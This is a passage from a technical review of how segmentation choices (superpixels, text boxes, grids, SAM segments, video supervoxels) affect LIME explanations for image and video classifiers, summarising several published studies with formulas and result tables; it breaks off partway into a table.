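The split can be very uneven. If just one of the shape's 500 pixels falls across a segment border, the classifier still needs both segments, and each scores 0.5. For example, the shape might be a white bird with the last pixel of its wing tip in a large segment of dark sky. LIME then gives the bird and the sky equal importance. Moving the border by one pixel changes the bird's score to 1 and the sky's to 0. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the 0.5 score is about 0.016, so the change is about 30 times larger than the sampling noise.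 Taking more samples would make the change clearer.

Real classifiers seldom depend so heavily on a single pixel. If the output grew in proportion to the visible area of the bird, the sky would score 0.002. The halving comes from the all-or-nothing response, whether the classifier needs every part of the shape or just one. A classifier that returns 1 when any part is visible has an average output of 1 with segment $j$ shown and $1-1/2^p$ overall. Twice the difference is again $1/2^{p-1}$, so these two opposite classifiers get identical scores once the shape is cut. Most real networks probably fall between the all-or-nothing response and the proportional one.

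The segments also affect how much the scores vary between runs. When the shape fits inside one segment, the surrogate reproduces the classifier perfectly and every run gives the same scores, apart from the small effect of the penalty. If the shape crosses four segments, each score of 0.125 has a standard error of 0.013, about a tenth of its size. Scores that vary widely between runs can therefore be a sign of badly placed segment borders.

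### What a score adds up

A linear classifier shows a different side of the problem, because cutting an object in two creates no interaction for the surrogate to miss. Its output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $f(x)=\sum_u\lambda_u x_u$. As before, pixel $u$ has the value $\xi_u$ when visible and $\bar\xi_u$ when hidden. If $J_j$ is the set of pixels in segment $j$, the output for an altered picture is

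$$f(x)=\sum_u\lambda_u\bar\xi_u+\sum_j z_j\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

This is already a linear function of the on/off vector, so the surrogate can copy it exactly. The limit score is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

whatever the bandwidth. In words, LIME takes how much each pixel changes when hidden, multiplies it by the pixel's coefficient, and adds up the results over the segment.

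LIME gives each segment a single score, so opposite effects within a segment cancel. Suppose a dog's ear raises the output by 0.30 and its collar lowers it by 0.40, compared with replacing each with black. As separate segments, they score 0.30 and −0.40. If the segmentation algorithm puts them in one segment, the score is −0.10, and LIME marks the ear as evidence against the prediction. If the effects were 0.30 and −0.30, the combined segment would score 0 and look irrelevant.

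A segment can also score 0 because of LIME's default replacement, the segment's mean colour. If the segment has a uniform colour, the mean equals the original, so every difference $\xi_u-\bar\xi_u$ is 0 and so is the score. A patch of snow can therefore score near zero even if the classifier relies on it. Mean colours work poorly with Quickshift and SLIC because both try to produce segments of uniform colour, and the more uniform a segment is, the less the replacement hides.

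A segment with varied pixels can also get a score of 0. If the classifier gives all the segment's pixels the same coefficient $\lambda$, the score is $\lambda\sum_{u\in J_j}(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$, which is 0 because differences from a mean always add up to 0. For example, if a linear classifier measured only the average brightness of a patch of snow, LIME would give that patch a score of 0, even though the classifier's output depends on nothing else.

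Merging segments can also create a score where there was none. Suppose a white strip of 10 pixels lies next to a black strip of 10 pixels, where white is 1 and black is 0. The classifier detects the edge between them by multiplying each pixel in the white strip by 0.02 and each pixel in the black strip by −0.02, then adding the results. Its output is 0.20.

| Segments | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|
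| White strip alone | White | 0 |
| Black strip alone | Black | 0 |
| Both strips together | Mid-grey | 0.20 |

Hiding the two strips removes the edge between them if they form one segment, but not if each strip is its own segment. Superpixel algorithms tend to put borders along strong edges, so when LIME fills hidden segments with their mean colours, it may miss the contrasts that an image classifier relies on. If LIME always used black as the replacement, the white strip would score 0.20, the black strip 0 and the two together 0.20, so the scores would add up.

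Neural networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui checked how far this result applies to them. They averaged a network's gradients at 20 points between the original picture and the fully hidden one, which gives a linear approximation of the network. Then they computed the scores from the formula above and compared the top five segments with LIME's, using 1,000 pictures for each network. On CIFAR-10, the average Jaccard index was 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest of the small networks. For large networks on ordinary photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Two random lists would score about 0.05, so the linear formula explains a good part of what LIME highlights, even for large networks. Sampling noise in LIME's list and interactions between segments probably account for much of the rest.

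### Why two exact explanations can disagree

These examples are instances of a general argument:

1. Segments are the only features LIME has. All the pixels in a segment appear and disappear together, so LIME can't learn anything about one of them separately.
2. Different segments therefore produce different altered pictures. With mean colours, they even change what a hidden pixel looks like.
3. The surrogate is then solving a different regression, with different data and usually a different number of unknowns, and this regression has its own limit.
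4. Nothing guarantees that two such limits treat a given patch of pixels alike. Two explanations can both be exact and still disagree about it.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* makes the same point, that changing the segmentation "changes the explanation problem itself". It adds that the segmentation also determines whether hiding a segment makes sense. Removing a whole block of text from a scanned page leaves a plausible page, but removing an arbitrary fragment of a block may not.

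The first three steps follow from how LIME works. The fourth shows only that explanations can disagree. For a linear classifier with a fixed replacement colour, splitting a segment divides its score into parts that add up to the original. The ear and the collar are consistent in this sense, because their combined effect is −0.10. With an all-or-nothing classifier or mean colours, the totals can differ. Experiments are needed to measure how much explanations of real networks change.

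### A different question, or an unstable answer?

It is fair to object that these differences between explanations are not instability. How much the ear matters is a different question from how much the ear and collar matter together, so the answers should be expected to differ. On this view, LIME's answer to each question is correct, because the segmentation is part of the question.

The objection holds when the user chose the segments for a reason. In LIMEcraft, a tool by Hryniewska and colleagues, a user can outline a skin lesion by hand, or load a radiologist's mask of a lung lesion, and ask whether the classifier relies on it. Since the user is asking about the outlined region, a different outline would change the question, and a different score would be no cause for concern.

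When the segments come from a default setting, changing them can change LIME's explanation even though the user's question stays the same. Someone who runs LIME on a photograph of a wolf wants to know which parts of the picture led to the prediction. They probably don't know that Quickshift, which divides the picture into segments, has a kernel size setting, here set to 4. If a kernel size of 5 would have moved the highlight from the wolf to the snow, that is as much an instability to the user as a change caused by the random seed. It is also harder to notice, because running LIME again with the same settings won't reveal it.

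There is also no single correct setting. The documentation for VLFeat, a computer vision library with its own version of Quickshift, suggests choosing the distance at which to cut links either by hand or by cross-validation, that is, by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best. LIME has no obvious measure of performance for this comparison, because a higher $R^2$ may only mean that the segments have made the regression easier. DEEL-AI makes Quickshift the default in Xplique too, but tells users that how they divide the picture has a large effect on the quality of the explanation.

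In many real cases, the user has a reason for some segment borders but not for others. Even in LIMEcraft, the user draws only the outline, and a clustering algorithm divides the areas inside and outside it into smaller segments. With a skin lesion, for example, the user has a reason for the border between the lesion and the healthy skin, but probably none for the borders within the lesion. If the lesion as a whole keeps a high score however the algorithm divides it, the user can conclude that the lesion matters to the model's prediction. But if the highlight moves from one part of the lesion to another when the number of segments changes, the user shouldn't draw conclusions from which part is highlighted.

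## Experiments with other ways of cutting the image

Superpixels follow colour borders, which may not match the features a classifier uses. Researchers have instead tried cutting images along lines of text, cell nuclei and the outlines of objects, and have let users draw the borders. Several found that repeated runs of LIME then agreed more closely. But most of these experiments also changed the number of segments, and having fewer segments makes LIME more stable whatever their shape.

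In an early comparison, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet50 network to recognise blood cells infected with malaria and used LIME to explain 85 of its correct answers. They marked the relevant area of each picture by hand and used the Jaccard index to measure its overlap with LIME's top segment. Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, scored 0.52. Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which joins similar neighbouring pixels step by step, scored 0.86. SLIC scored 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which grows evenly sized segments from a set of starting points, scored 0.98.

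The default Quickshift was at a disadvantage because Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other algorithms to maximise this overlap. When they tuned Quickshift too, its overlap rose to 0.89, so about four fifths of its gap to the best algorithm came from its settings. The overlap depends both on whether LIME picks the right segment and on how well the segment's borders fit the parasite. Tuning improves the fit but provides no more information about the classifier. They also didn't measure whether repeated runs agreed.

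### Text boxes on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* directly measured the stability of LIME's explanations. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which have similar layouts and which the network often confuses. LIME filled hidden segments with black, used no ridge penalty, and drew between 100 and 8,000 samples.

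For the new segments, a text-recognition program drew a box around each piece of text on the page, and each box became a segment. Another version ignored the text and cut the page into a 4 by 4 grid. The remaining versions kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid that ranged from a single cell to 30 by 10 cells. The stability column gives the average Spearman correlation between runs with the same segments.

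| Segments | Stability | Surrogate's R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
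| Text boxes, 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The paper's prose gives the 4 by 4 grid a deletion score of 0.389, but its results table has 0.126.

Text boxes beat both superpixel algorithms on every measure, and the researchers conclude that segments should match the structure of the page. Their stability results only partly support this, because the most stable explanations came from the plain grid, which cuts through words and paragraphs. With a 10 by 10 or finer grid around them, the text boxes also produced less stable explanations than SLIC did.

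A higher R² does not always come with more stable explanations. Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC, although its explanations agree far less from run to run. As the grid around the text boxes gets finer, R² first falls, but it rises from 0.244 to 0.285 between the 10 by 10 and 30 by 10 grids while stability keeps falling. A surrogate with many segments and too few samples could produce this rise by fitting noise.

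The good insertion and deletion scores for text boxes seem to depend on whether LIME can black out the rest of the page. When the text boxes are the only segments, the blank paper presumably stays visible in every sample. When the researchers kept the same text boxes but made the blank paper a segment too, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and the deletion score rose from 0.031 to 0.359.

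### The identification codes

Text boxes also exposed a shortcut that networks take on RVL-CDIP, where many pages carry identification codes specific to their category. Earlier research cited in the study found that networks rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions. The researchers checked 60 pages by hand, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code above everything else. With SLIC, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so a user looking at LIME's five highlighted segments would have had no reason to suspect the code.

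This is the best evidence so far that the choice of segments can hide something important about a classifier, but the count is one-sided. The researchers looked up SLIC's ranking only for pages where text boxes ranked the code first, so they couldn't discover pages where SLIC did better. Covering only the code on each of the 15 pages and rerunning the network would show directly how much the code mattered there.

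They blame SLIC for merging the code with the paper around it. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because hiding the larger segment still hides the code. If the classifier needs the whole code, splitting it among several segments would harm the explanation more than merging it with the paper, as with the divided shape in the earlier example. Replacing hidden segments with black may also contribute. A typical SLIC sample turns half the page black, including the paper, while a text-box sample leaves the paper unchanged. If the network can hardly recognise an invoice on a half-black page, the code will make little difference in most samples, whichever segment contains it.

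### Why fewer segments agree better

A short calculation shows how much the number of segments matters. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the limit scores across the segments of one picture, and let $e$ be the standard error of each score. Two runs share the limit scores but have separate errors, so the correlation between them is about

$$r\approx\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2},\qquad e^2\approx\frac{4s^2}{n-d-2}.$$

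Cutting the picture more finely makes $\tau$ smaller, because the same total effect has to cover more segments. Suppose the scores always add up to 0.9 and vary by as much as their average, so that $\tau=0.9/d$. With $s=0.2$ throughout:

| Segments | Correlation between runs of 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 470 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 6,500 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 18,000 |
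| 200 | 0.09 | 71,000 |

Doubling the number of segments roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the segments or on whether they mean anything to a person.

The stability of real explanations should decline more slowly than this, because a few strong segments usually stand out. In the document study, the text boxes also stayed whole while the grid around them became finer. Still, the pattern is the same, and it also appeared on individual pages. Pages with more segments had less stable explanations and needed more samples before the runs agreed.

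The sample weights could make this worse. The study used the Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of 1. Its printed formula gives a sample with $h$ hidden segments the weight $e^{-\sqrt h}$. With those weights, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 880 equally weighted ones for any realistic number of segments. The lime package would use $e^{-h/2}$ with the same settings, and 1,000 samples would be equivalent to about 390 equally weighted ones for a page with 16 segments, but only about 30 for a page with 60. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which formula the code uses.

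Grouping pixels has a similar effect on explanations that don't use LIME. Saliency maps, which score pixels using a network's gradients, change when someone retrains the network. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that grouping the pixels reduced this variance.

This makes several reported improvements hard to interpret. In *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021) explained a tumour classifier for microscope images using the outlines of cell nuclei as segments, plus nine squares for the background. With 200 samples, the Spearman correlation between runs was 0.18, which is still very low but higher than the 0.015 for standard LIME. Runs agreed more on the top-ranked segment, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.38 for standard LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers credit the medical meaning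 of the segments, but they didn't hold the number of segments fixed.

Two rows in the document study come close to separating the effect of the number of segments from that of their shape. Text boxes alone had a stability of 0.933, and adding the rest of the page as a single segment reduced it to 0.875. One extra segment can't account for much of that drop. A more plausible reason is that blackening the paper weakens the effect of every text box at once, which creates interactions that a linear surrogate can't fit. So the number of segments isn't the only thing that matters, but stability fell here because of what LIME could hide, not because the segments matched the text poorly.

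### Segments from a foundation model

The clearest test with a matched number of segments comes from Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*. Their method, DSEG-LIME, gets its segments from a foundation model, a large network trained on enough data to be useful for many tasks. They mainly use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can outline objects and their parts without knowing what they are. The procedure has five steps:

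1. SAM proposes outlines for everything it can separate in the picture, from whole objects to small details.
2. DSEG-LIME discards any region smaller than 500 pixels.
3. It arranges the rest in a tree. A region that lies mostly inside another becomes its child, so a door goes under the car it belongs to.
4. It takes the regions at the top of the tree as segments and adds any leftover pixels to the nearest one.
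5. LIME scores these segments. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME divides the highest-scoring ones into their children and LIME runs again.

In one example, the first round highlights an entire airliner and the second picks out its body.

Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four conventional algorithms on 100 pictures, three of them computer-generated. They adjusted the conventional algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, around 21 per picture on average. Each explanation used 256 samples. They ran every explanation 16 times and calculated the standard deviation of each segment's score, so lower values are better. These are the averages for ordinary LIME on four networks:

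| Network | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

Most of the large differences between segmentation algorithms disappeared when the number of segments was matched. SAM was the most stable for two networks, tied for last on ConvNeXt, and was the least stable for ResNet-101. The network affected stability more than the segmentation algorithm did.

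But the standard deviation doesn't show whether the order of the segments changed. With EfficientNetB4, the scores for SAM's segments were more unequal than those for the other algorithms' segments. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are the same, was 0.53, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the others. By the formula above, rankings would agree somewhat better if the scores were more spread out and the error stayed the same. Well-placed borders may therefore help stability, but probably by much less than the document study's rise from 0.432 to 0.933 suggests.

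Knab and colleagues also argue that SAM's advantage in stability grows with the number of segments. They illustrate this with a photograph of a gorilla, explained eight times with each algorithm. SAM outlined the whole animal as one segment, which scored clearly higher than the rest. The other algorithms gave more variable scores, but a single photograph is weak evidence for the general claim.

Another test combined SAM's segments with SLICE, the blurring method, on 50 pictures. On average, 2.6 segments changed sign between runs with SAM and 31.3 with Quickshift. Some of this difference may arise because Quickshift produced more segments, so more could change sign. The rankings of the top segments were about equally stable with both.

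The gains were larger in how well the highlighted areas accounted for the prediction. With ordinary LIME and EfficientNetB4, hiding the highlighted segments changed the predicted class in 72 of 100 pictures for SAM, compared with 33 to 44 for the other algorithms. Some of that advantage comes from SAM's larger highlights, which covered 17% of the picture, while the others covered 12% to 15%. Keeping only the highlighted segments preserved the class in 77 pictures for SAM and 79 for Watershed.

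In a test that deleted segments one at a time, SAM scored 1.12 with ordinary LIME, which was worse than SLIC's 0.81 (lower is better), but between 0.44 and 0.50 with three modified versions of LIME. Those versions hardly differed from ordinary LIME on the other measures, so the large difference here is hard to explain.

More detailed explanations were less stable. At the second level of the tree, the average standard deviation rose from 0.010 to 0.014, and hiding the highlighted segments changed the class in 45 pictures instead of 72.

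SAM can also fail completely. It treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as one segment, so LIME had no segments to compare. SLIC divided the same photograph well enough for LIME to produce an explanation. SAM's benefits were less evident for networks that take small images, such as ResNet-101. Knab and colleagues expect traditional algorithms to do as well or better when finding the right features takes specialist knowledge.

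### Better explanations with 49 segments

Pihlgren and Främling also held the number of segments nearly constant when they compared more than 300 procedures, using a 7 by 7 grid and starting SLIC with 49 centres. They tested both on the first ImageNet validation picture of each class with three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took close to a billion classifier runs. Replacing the grid with superpixels improved the results, and the improvement can't come from having fewer segments. It was larger than the differences between most of the formulas for computing the scores.

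These experiments measured the quality of the explanations, not their stability. Explanations based on a grid might be at least as consistent from run to run as those based on superpixels and still describe the classifier less accurately.

Their results for small numbers of samples also help explain why LIME failed with 50 samples and 49 segments, because they show that 50 runs of the classifier can support a better explanation than LIME produced. With the same kind of random samples, LIME's formula scored 6.8 points and the formula from RISE, another method based on hiding segments, scored 16.0. RISE gives each segment the average output over the samples that show it, so it doesn't have to solve for 50 unknowns at once. LIME's formula improved to 13.3 when the samples hid one segment at a time, which also took no more than 50 samples. With 400 random samples, LIME overtook RISE, by 24.1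 to 22.9.

### What meaningful segments can hide

In a study by Knab and colleagues, people preferred explanations whose segments matched objects. The 87 participants saw 20 pictures, each with five explanations, and rated how well each explanation conveyed the predicted class, from 1 to 5. Explanations using SAM's segments averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for Felzenszwalb's and 1.99 for Quickshift's. Participants rated the SAM explanation best in about 60% of cases.

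But participants were asked which picture "best explain[s] the concept", such as an airliner, and a neat cut-out of an airliner is a good answer even if the network relied on the runway. The study shows that people find SAM's segments easy to read, but it can't show that the explanations are right.

When a whole object forms a single segment, LIME's explanation may not show which part of it mattered. Knab and colleagues tested a photograph of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra" with 17% probability. LIME highlighted the whole animal at the first level of the tree and its stripes only at the second. Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in *ExpLIMEable*, which presents a tool for comparing LIME's settings on brain scans. They suggest tentatively, without measurements, that LIME is more robust when a tumour forms one large segment.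 But very large segments made LIME mark most of the brain as evidence of a tumour, apparently including healthy tissue.

DSEG-LIME can also miss small details because it drops regions below 500 pixels, the area of a square about 22 pixels wide. A watermark or a code smaller than that gets no score of its own, and its pixels are added to the nearest segment. If that segment is the dog, LIME will attribute the watermark's effect to the dog.

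The text boxes in the document study revealed a shortcut that was itself a piece of text. If the network had instead relied on a punched hole or a shadow in the margin, text boxes alone would not have revealed it, because no sample would have hidden the margin.

People who draw their own segments, as in LIMEcraft, face the same problem. In an example from Hryniewska and colleagues, ordinary LIME cut a skin lesion into only two pieces but divided the healthy skin into much smaller ones. Users can outline an area to ask for more detail where it is useful. Twenty people who tried both tools rated LIMEcraft higher on every question and particularly valued choosing their own segments, but they disagreed about whether they would use it again.

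Hryniewska and colleagues warn that users won't mark something they don't expect to matter. In one of their own tests, their network classified a picture of a lesion as a harmless mole with 55% probability. When they digitally removed the hair, that probability fell to 34% and melanoma became the most likely class. A user who outlined only the lesion, as even a careful person might, would have had no segment for the hair. The test used only one picture and a rather weak network, with an accuracy of 65%.

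A user can check for this by hiding all the meaningful segments at once. If the probability stays high, the classifier is getting evidence from somewhere else. Another easy check is to run LIME again with a plain grid, which doesn't depend on assumptions about what should matter. A strong score in a grid cell outside the expected object is worth a closer look if it persists with a new random seed.

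### Averaging over several segmentations

None of these methods determines which segmentation to use, so one option is to use several and average the results. RISE already does something similar. Pihlgren and Främling explain that its original version shifts its grid by a few pixels between samples, so that the same pixels aren't always at the centre of a cell. This works because RISE scores pixels directly. The other methods need the same segments in every sample, so Pihlgren and Främling left the shifts out of their comparison.

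They did test a milder remedy, which softens the borders between segments but leaves them in the same places. Hidden segments faded out gradually towards their borders, and each pixel's score was a mixture of the scores of nearby segments. For LIME, this raised quality from 15.0 to 16.8 points with a grid and from 17.4 to 18.2 with superpixels.

LIME could average over segmentations by running separately on each one. If $j_m(u)$ is the segment that contains pixel $u$ in segmentation $m$, the average score of the pixel over $M$ segmentations is

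$$\bar\beta(u)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta^{(m)}_{j_m(u)} .$$

In the earlier example, the white bird's score falls from 1 to 0.5 when a single pixel of its wing lands in the sky's segment. If that happens in one segmentation out of five, the average score is 0.9 for the bird and 0.1 for the sky. The average is far less sensitive to the position of one border. The segmentations should have segments of similar size, because otherwise the scores aren't comparable pixel by pixel.

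Averaging over several segmentations can take little extra computing. With a total of 1,000 samples, 60 segments and $s=0.2$, the standard error is 0.013 for a single segmentation, about 0.015 when the samples are divided among five, and about 0.021 when they are divided among ten. Beyond ten segmentations, the error rises quickly because each regression has barely more samples than unknowns.

DSEG-LIME, LIMEcraft and the document study all explain a picture with one segmentation at a time, so they don't show how well averaging over several would work. Averaging would also leave some of the dependence on segmentation in place. An average over ten Quickshift settings still reflects Quickshift's tendency to group similar colours, and an average over SAM's outlines is still based on treating objects as the natural units. A user would need to see the spread along with the average, because a pixel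 with an average score of 0.5 might score 0.5 under every segmentation, or 1 under half of them and 0 under the rest.

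## How segment-based explanation has been extended to video

A video classifier takes a clip, which is a sequence of frames, and returns class probabilities as an image classifier does. To explain a prediction, LIME has to cut the clip into segments called supervoxels, which are groups of pixels that each cover an area in several frames. LIME hides and shows supervoxels just as it does superpixels, and the sample weights and the regression can stay the same. But the segmentation now has to set when each segment starts and ends, as well as where its borders run.

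### Four ways to cut a clip

The simplest way to segment a video is to divide it into a grid of space-time blocks. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of 7 by 7 squares with four layers in time, which makes 196 blocks. In a clip of 16 frames, each block covers the same square of the picture for four frames, regardless of what moves through it.

SLIC can cut all the frames at once by treating time as another coordinate. If the clip has $N$ pixels over all its frames and the user asks for $d$ supervoxels, the distance between a pixel and a centre becomes

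$$D=\sqrt{\Delta_c^2+m^2\,\frac{\Delta_p^2+\Delta_t^2}{S^2}},\qquad S=\sqrt[3]{N/d},$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the number of frames between them. By default, scikit-image counts a step of one frame the same as a step of one pixel, which makes the supervoxels long. With 200 supervoxels in a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, $S$ is 10, so a typical supervoxel lasts for 10 of the 16 frames. In a clip of 8 frames at 224 by 224 pixels, $S$ is nearly 13. A typical supervoxel then runs from the first frame to the last, and its score can't show when anything mattered. Giving time more weight makes the supervoxels shorter but wider. To last only four frames in the 16-frame clip, they would have to be about 16 pixels across, the same size as the blocks in the grid.

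Another approach segments only the first frame and carries the segments forward with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. A segment drawn around a ball should then follow the ball.

The newest approach tracks whole objects. In *Here comes the SAM*, Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb used SAM 2, the video-capable successor to the Segment Anything Model. It outlines objects in individual frames and links the outlines over time into "masklets", which serve as supervoxels. Paiva and colleagues put all the pixels that SAM 2 did not assign to an object into one extra segment.

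| Method | At a cut to another shot | When an object enters late | When only timing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A block that spans the cut mixes two shots | Blocks cover the object together with its background | Early and late blocks get separate scores |
| SLIC over all frames | Borders tend to follow the cut, except where colours match across it | The object gets its own supervoxels if its colours stand out | Scores differ over time only if supervoxels end partway through |
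| Optical flow | The flow has nothing real to follow, so segments land arbitrarily | The object has no segment of its own | Each segment has one score for the whole clip |
| SAM 2 | Tracks can break up or lose their object | The object gets a segment if SAM 2 outlines it in a later frame, and otherwise joins the leftover pixels | Each object has one score for its whole time on screen |

The entries for the grid and SLIC follow from how the two methods work. Researchers have seen the problems with the other two in practice. In an example from Gaya-Morey and colleagues, a person who was absent from the first frame ended up inside one very large region. Paiva and colleagues use "cluster collapse" to describe what happens to SAM 2's segments during abrupt scene changes and fast camera movement.

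Timing is hard to explain even with short supervoxels. The Something-Something V2 dataset, for example, has separate classes for pushing an object from left to right and from right to left. A classifier might return 1 if it sees the object on the left early in the clip and on the right later, and 0 otherwise. If a single supervoxel covers the object throughout the clip, LIME gives it a score of 1, as it would for a classifier that only recognised the object.

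With blocks, the classifier needs both the early block on the left and the late block on the right, so each scores 0.5, like the halves of a divided shape. A classifier that accepted the object in either block would produce the same scores. The linear surrogates for the two classifiers differ only in their intercepts, which a heat map doesn't show. The blocks show which moments matter, but a linear surrogate has no term for their order.

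### REVEX and Video LIME

REVEX is a framework that divides explanation by hiding parts of the input into seven steps, so that researchers can change one at a time. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used it to adapt six methods to video, including LIME:

| Step | What it decides | Choice in Video LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | How to cut the clip | SLIC over all frames, about 200 supervoxels |
| Feature selection | Which segments a sample hides | Each segment with probability 0.5 |
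| Sample selection | How many samples to draw | 1,000 |
| Feature removal | What replaces hidden segments | Gaussian blur with faded edges |
| Model behaviour | What to record for each sample | The classifier's prediction |
| Summary technique | How to turn the outputs into scores | A linear surrogate |
| Visualization | How to show the scores | A heat map of the positive scores |

They chose blur after trying solid colours. Black disturbed the clips so much that the networks couldn't identify the class, no matter which region was hidden. The faded edges keep the outline of a hidden supervoxel from looking like a new object.

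The other five methods use the same blur:

- Video Kernel SHAP has the same supervoxels and number of samples as Video LIME, but changes the sampling and the weights in order to estimate Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the segments could be added.
- Video RISE applies RISE's averaging formula to the grid of 196 blocks.
- Video LOCO hides one supervoxel at a time.
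- Video UP shows one supervoxel at a time and hides the rest.
- Video SOS slides a block through 1,183 positions in space and time.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared these six with four existing methods on three networks: TANet, TPN and TimeSformer. Of the existing methods, Grad-CAM and saliency tubes use a convolutional network's last layer, while AOSA and its variant AOSA-SGL move a patch along the optical flow. From each of three datasets, the researchers picked 30 random videos that all three networks classified correctly. Kinetics 400 and UCF101 contain YouTube videos of human actions, while ETRI-Activity3D shows daily activities at home, filmed with fixed cameras and no cuts.

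Each table cell gives the results for TANet, TPN and TimeSformer, in that order. The average drop is the percentage by which the prediction falls when every pixel is blurred, with lower-scoring pixels blurred more heavily.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.76 / 0.81 | 21 / 32 / 11 |
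| Video Kernel SHAP | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.69 / 0.74 | 27 / 38 / 19 |
| Video RISE | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 3 / 6 / 1 |
| Saliency tubes | 0.22 / 0.17 / – | 0.72 / 0.71 / – | 24 / 19 / – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 / 0.20 / – | 0.64 / 0.69 / – | 30 / 24 / – |
| Video LOCO | 0.31 / 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.66 / 0.72 | 73 / 76 / 61 |
| Video SOS | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.64 | 38 / 40 / 27 |
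| AOSA | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.66 | 34 / 22 / 22 |
| AOSA-SGL | 0.38 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.63 | 41 / 25 / 25 |
| Video UP | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 69 / 81 / 67 |

Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores for every network. The comparison with Video Kernel SHAP is the most informative, because the two methods use the same supervoxels, replacement and number of samples. Video RISE differs from Video LIME in both its segments and its formula, so its lower scores don't show whether SLIC is better than a grid. The tests blurred pixels in the same way as the six adapted methods, which probably put Grad-CAM and saliency tubes at a disadvantage.

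The deletion test itself may also be unreliable. In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that different versions of these tests ranked the same methods differently, and that random maps sometimes scored better than real explanations. They attribute this to deletion, which can produce unnatural inputs that mislead a network.

Video RISE had by far the best average drop, and Video LIME did worse than both saliency tubes and AOSA on TPN. The definition of average drop suggests that it favours dense maps, because a map that gave every pixel the top score would leave the clip unblurred and have a drop of zero. This may help RISE, which gives every block a positive score. Gaya-Morey and colleagues, however, suspect that the measure favours sparse maps.

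Video LIME was also unremarkable at locating the person performing the action. This was tested on the 30 UCF101 videos, which come with a box drawn around the person. Video LIME's highest-scoring point fell inside the box in 10 videos for TANet, 10 for TPN and 7 for TimeSformer, compared with 12, 16 and 13 for the best method on each network. Its highlighted area had a larger average overlap with the box than any other method's for TANet and TPN, but the overlap was only 17% and 18%. A low score can occur because the network relies on something other than the person. For a clip of cricket bowling, several methods identified the wicket, which lies outside the box, as the most important region.

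### Has anyone repeated a video explanation?

REVEX does not measure run-to-run stability. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report no second run of Video LIME on the same clip with new samples. They count 2,700 explanations, one for each combination of video, network and method, using 30 videos from each of three datasets, three networks and ten methods. The total should be 2,520, because Grad-CAM and saliency tubes don't work with TimeSformer.

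An older experiment comes closer. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, ran LIME with different numbers of samples and kept the segments fixed. They used two image networks on ImageNet and C3D, a video network, on 16-frame clips from Kinetics 400. The table shows how often a smaller run picked the same top segment as a run with 1,000 samples:

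| Samples | VGG16 (images) | ResNet50 (images) | C3D (video) |
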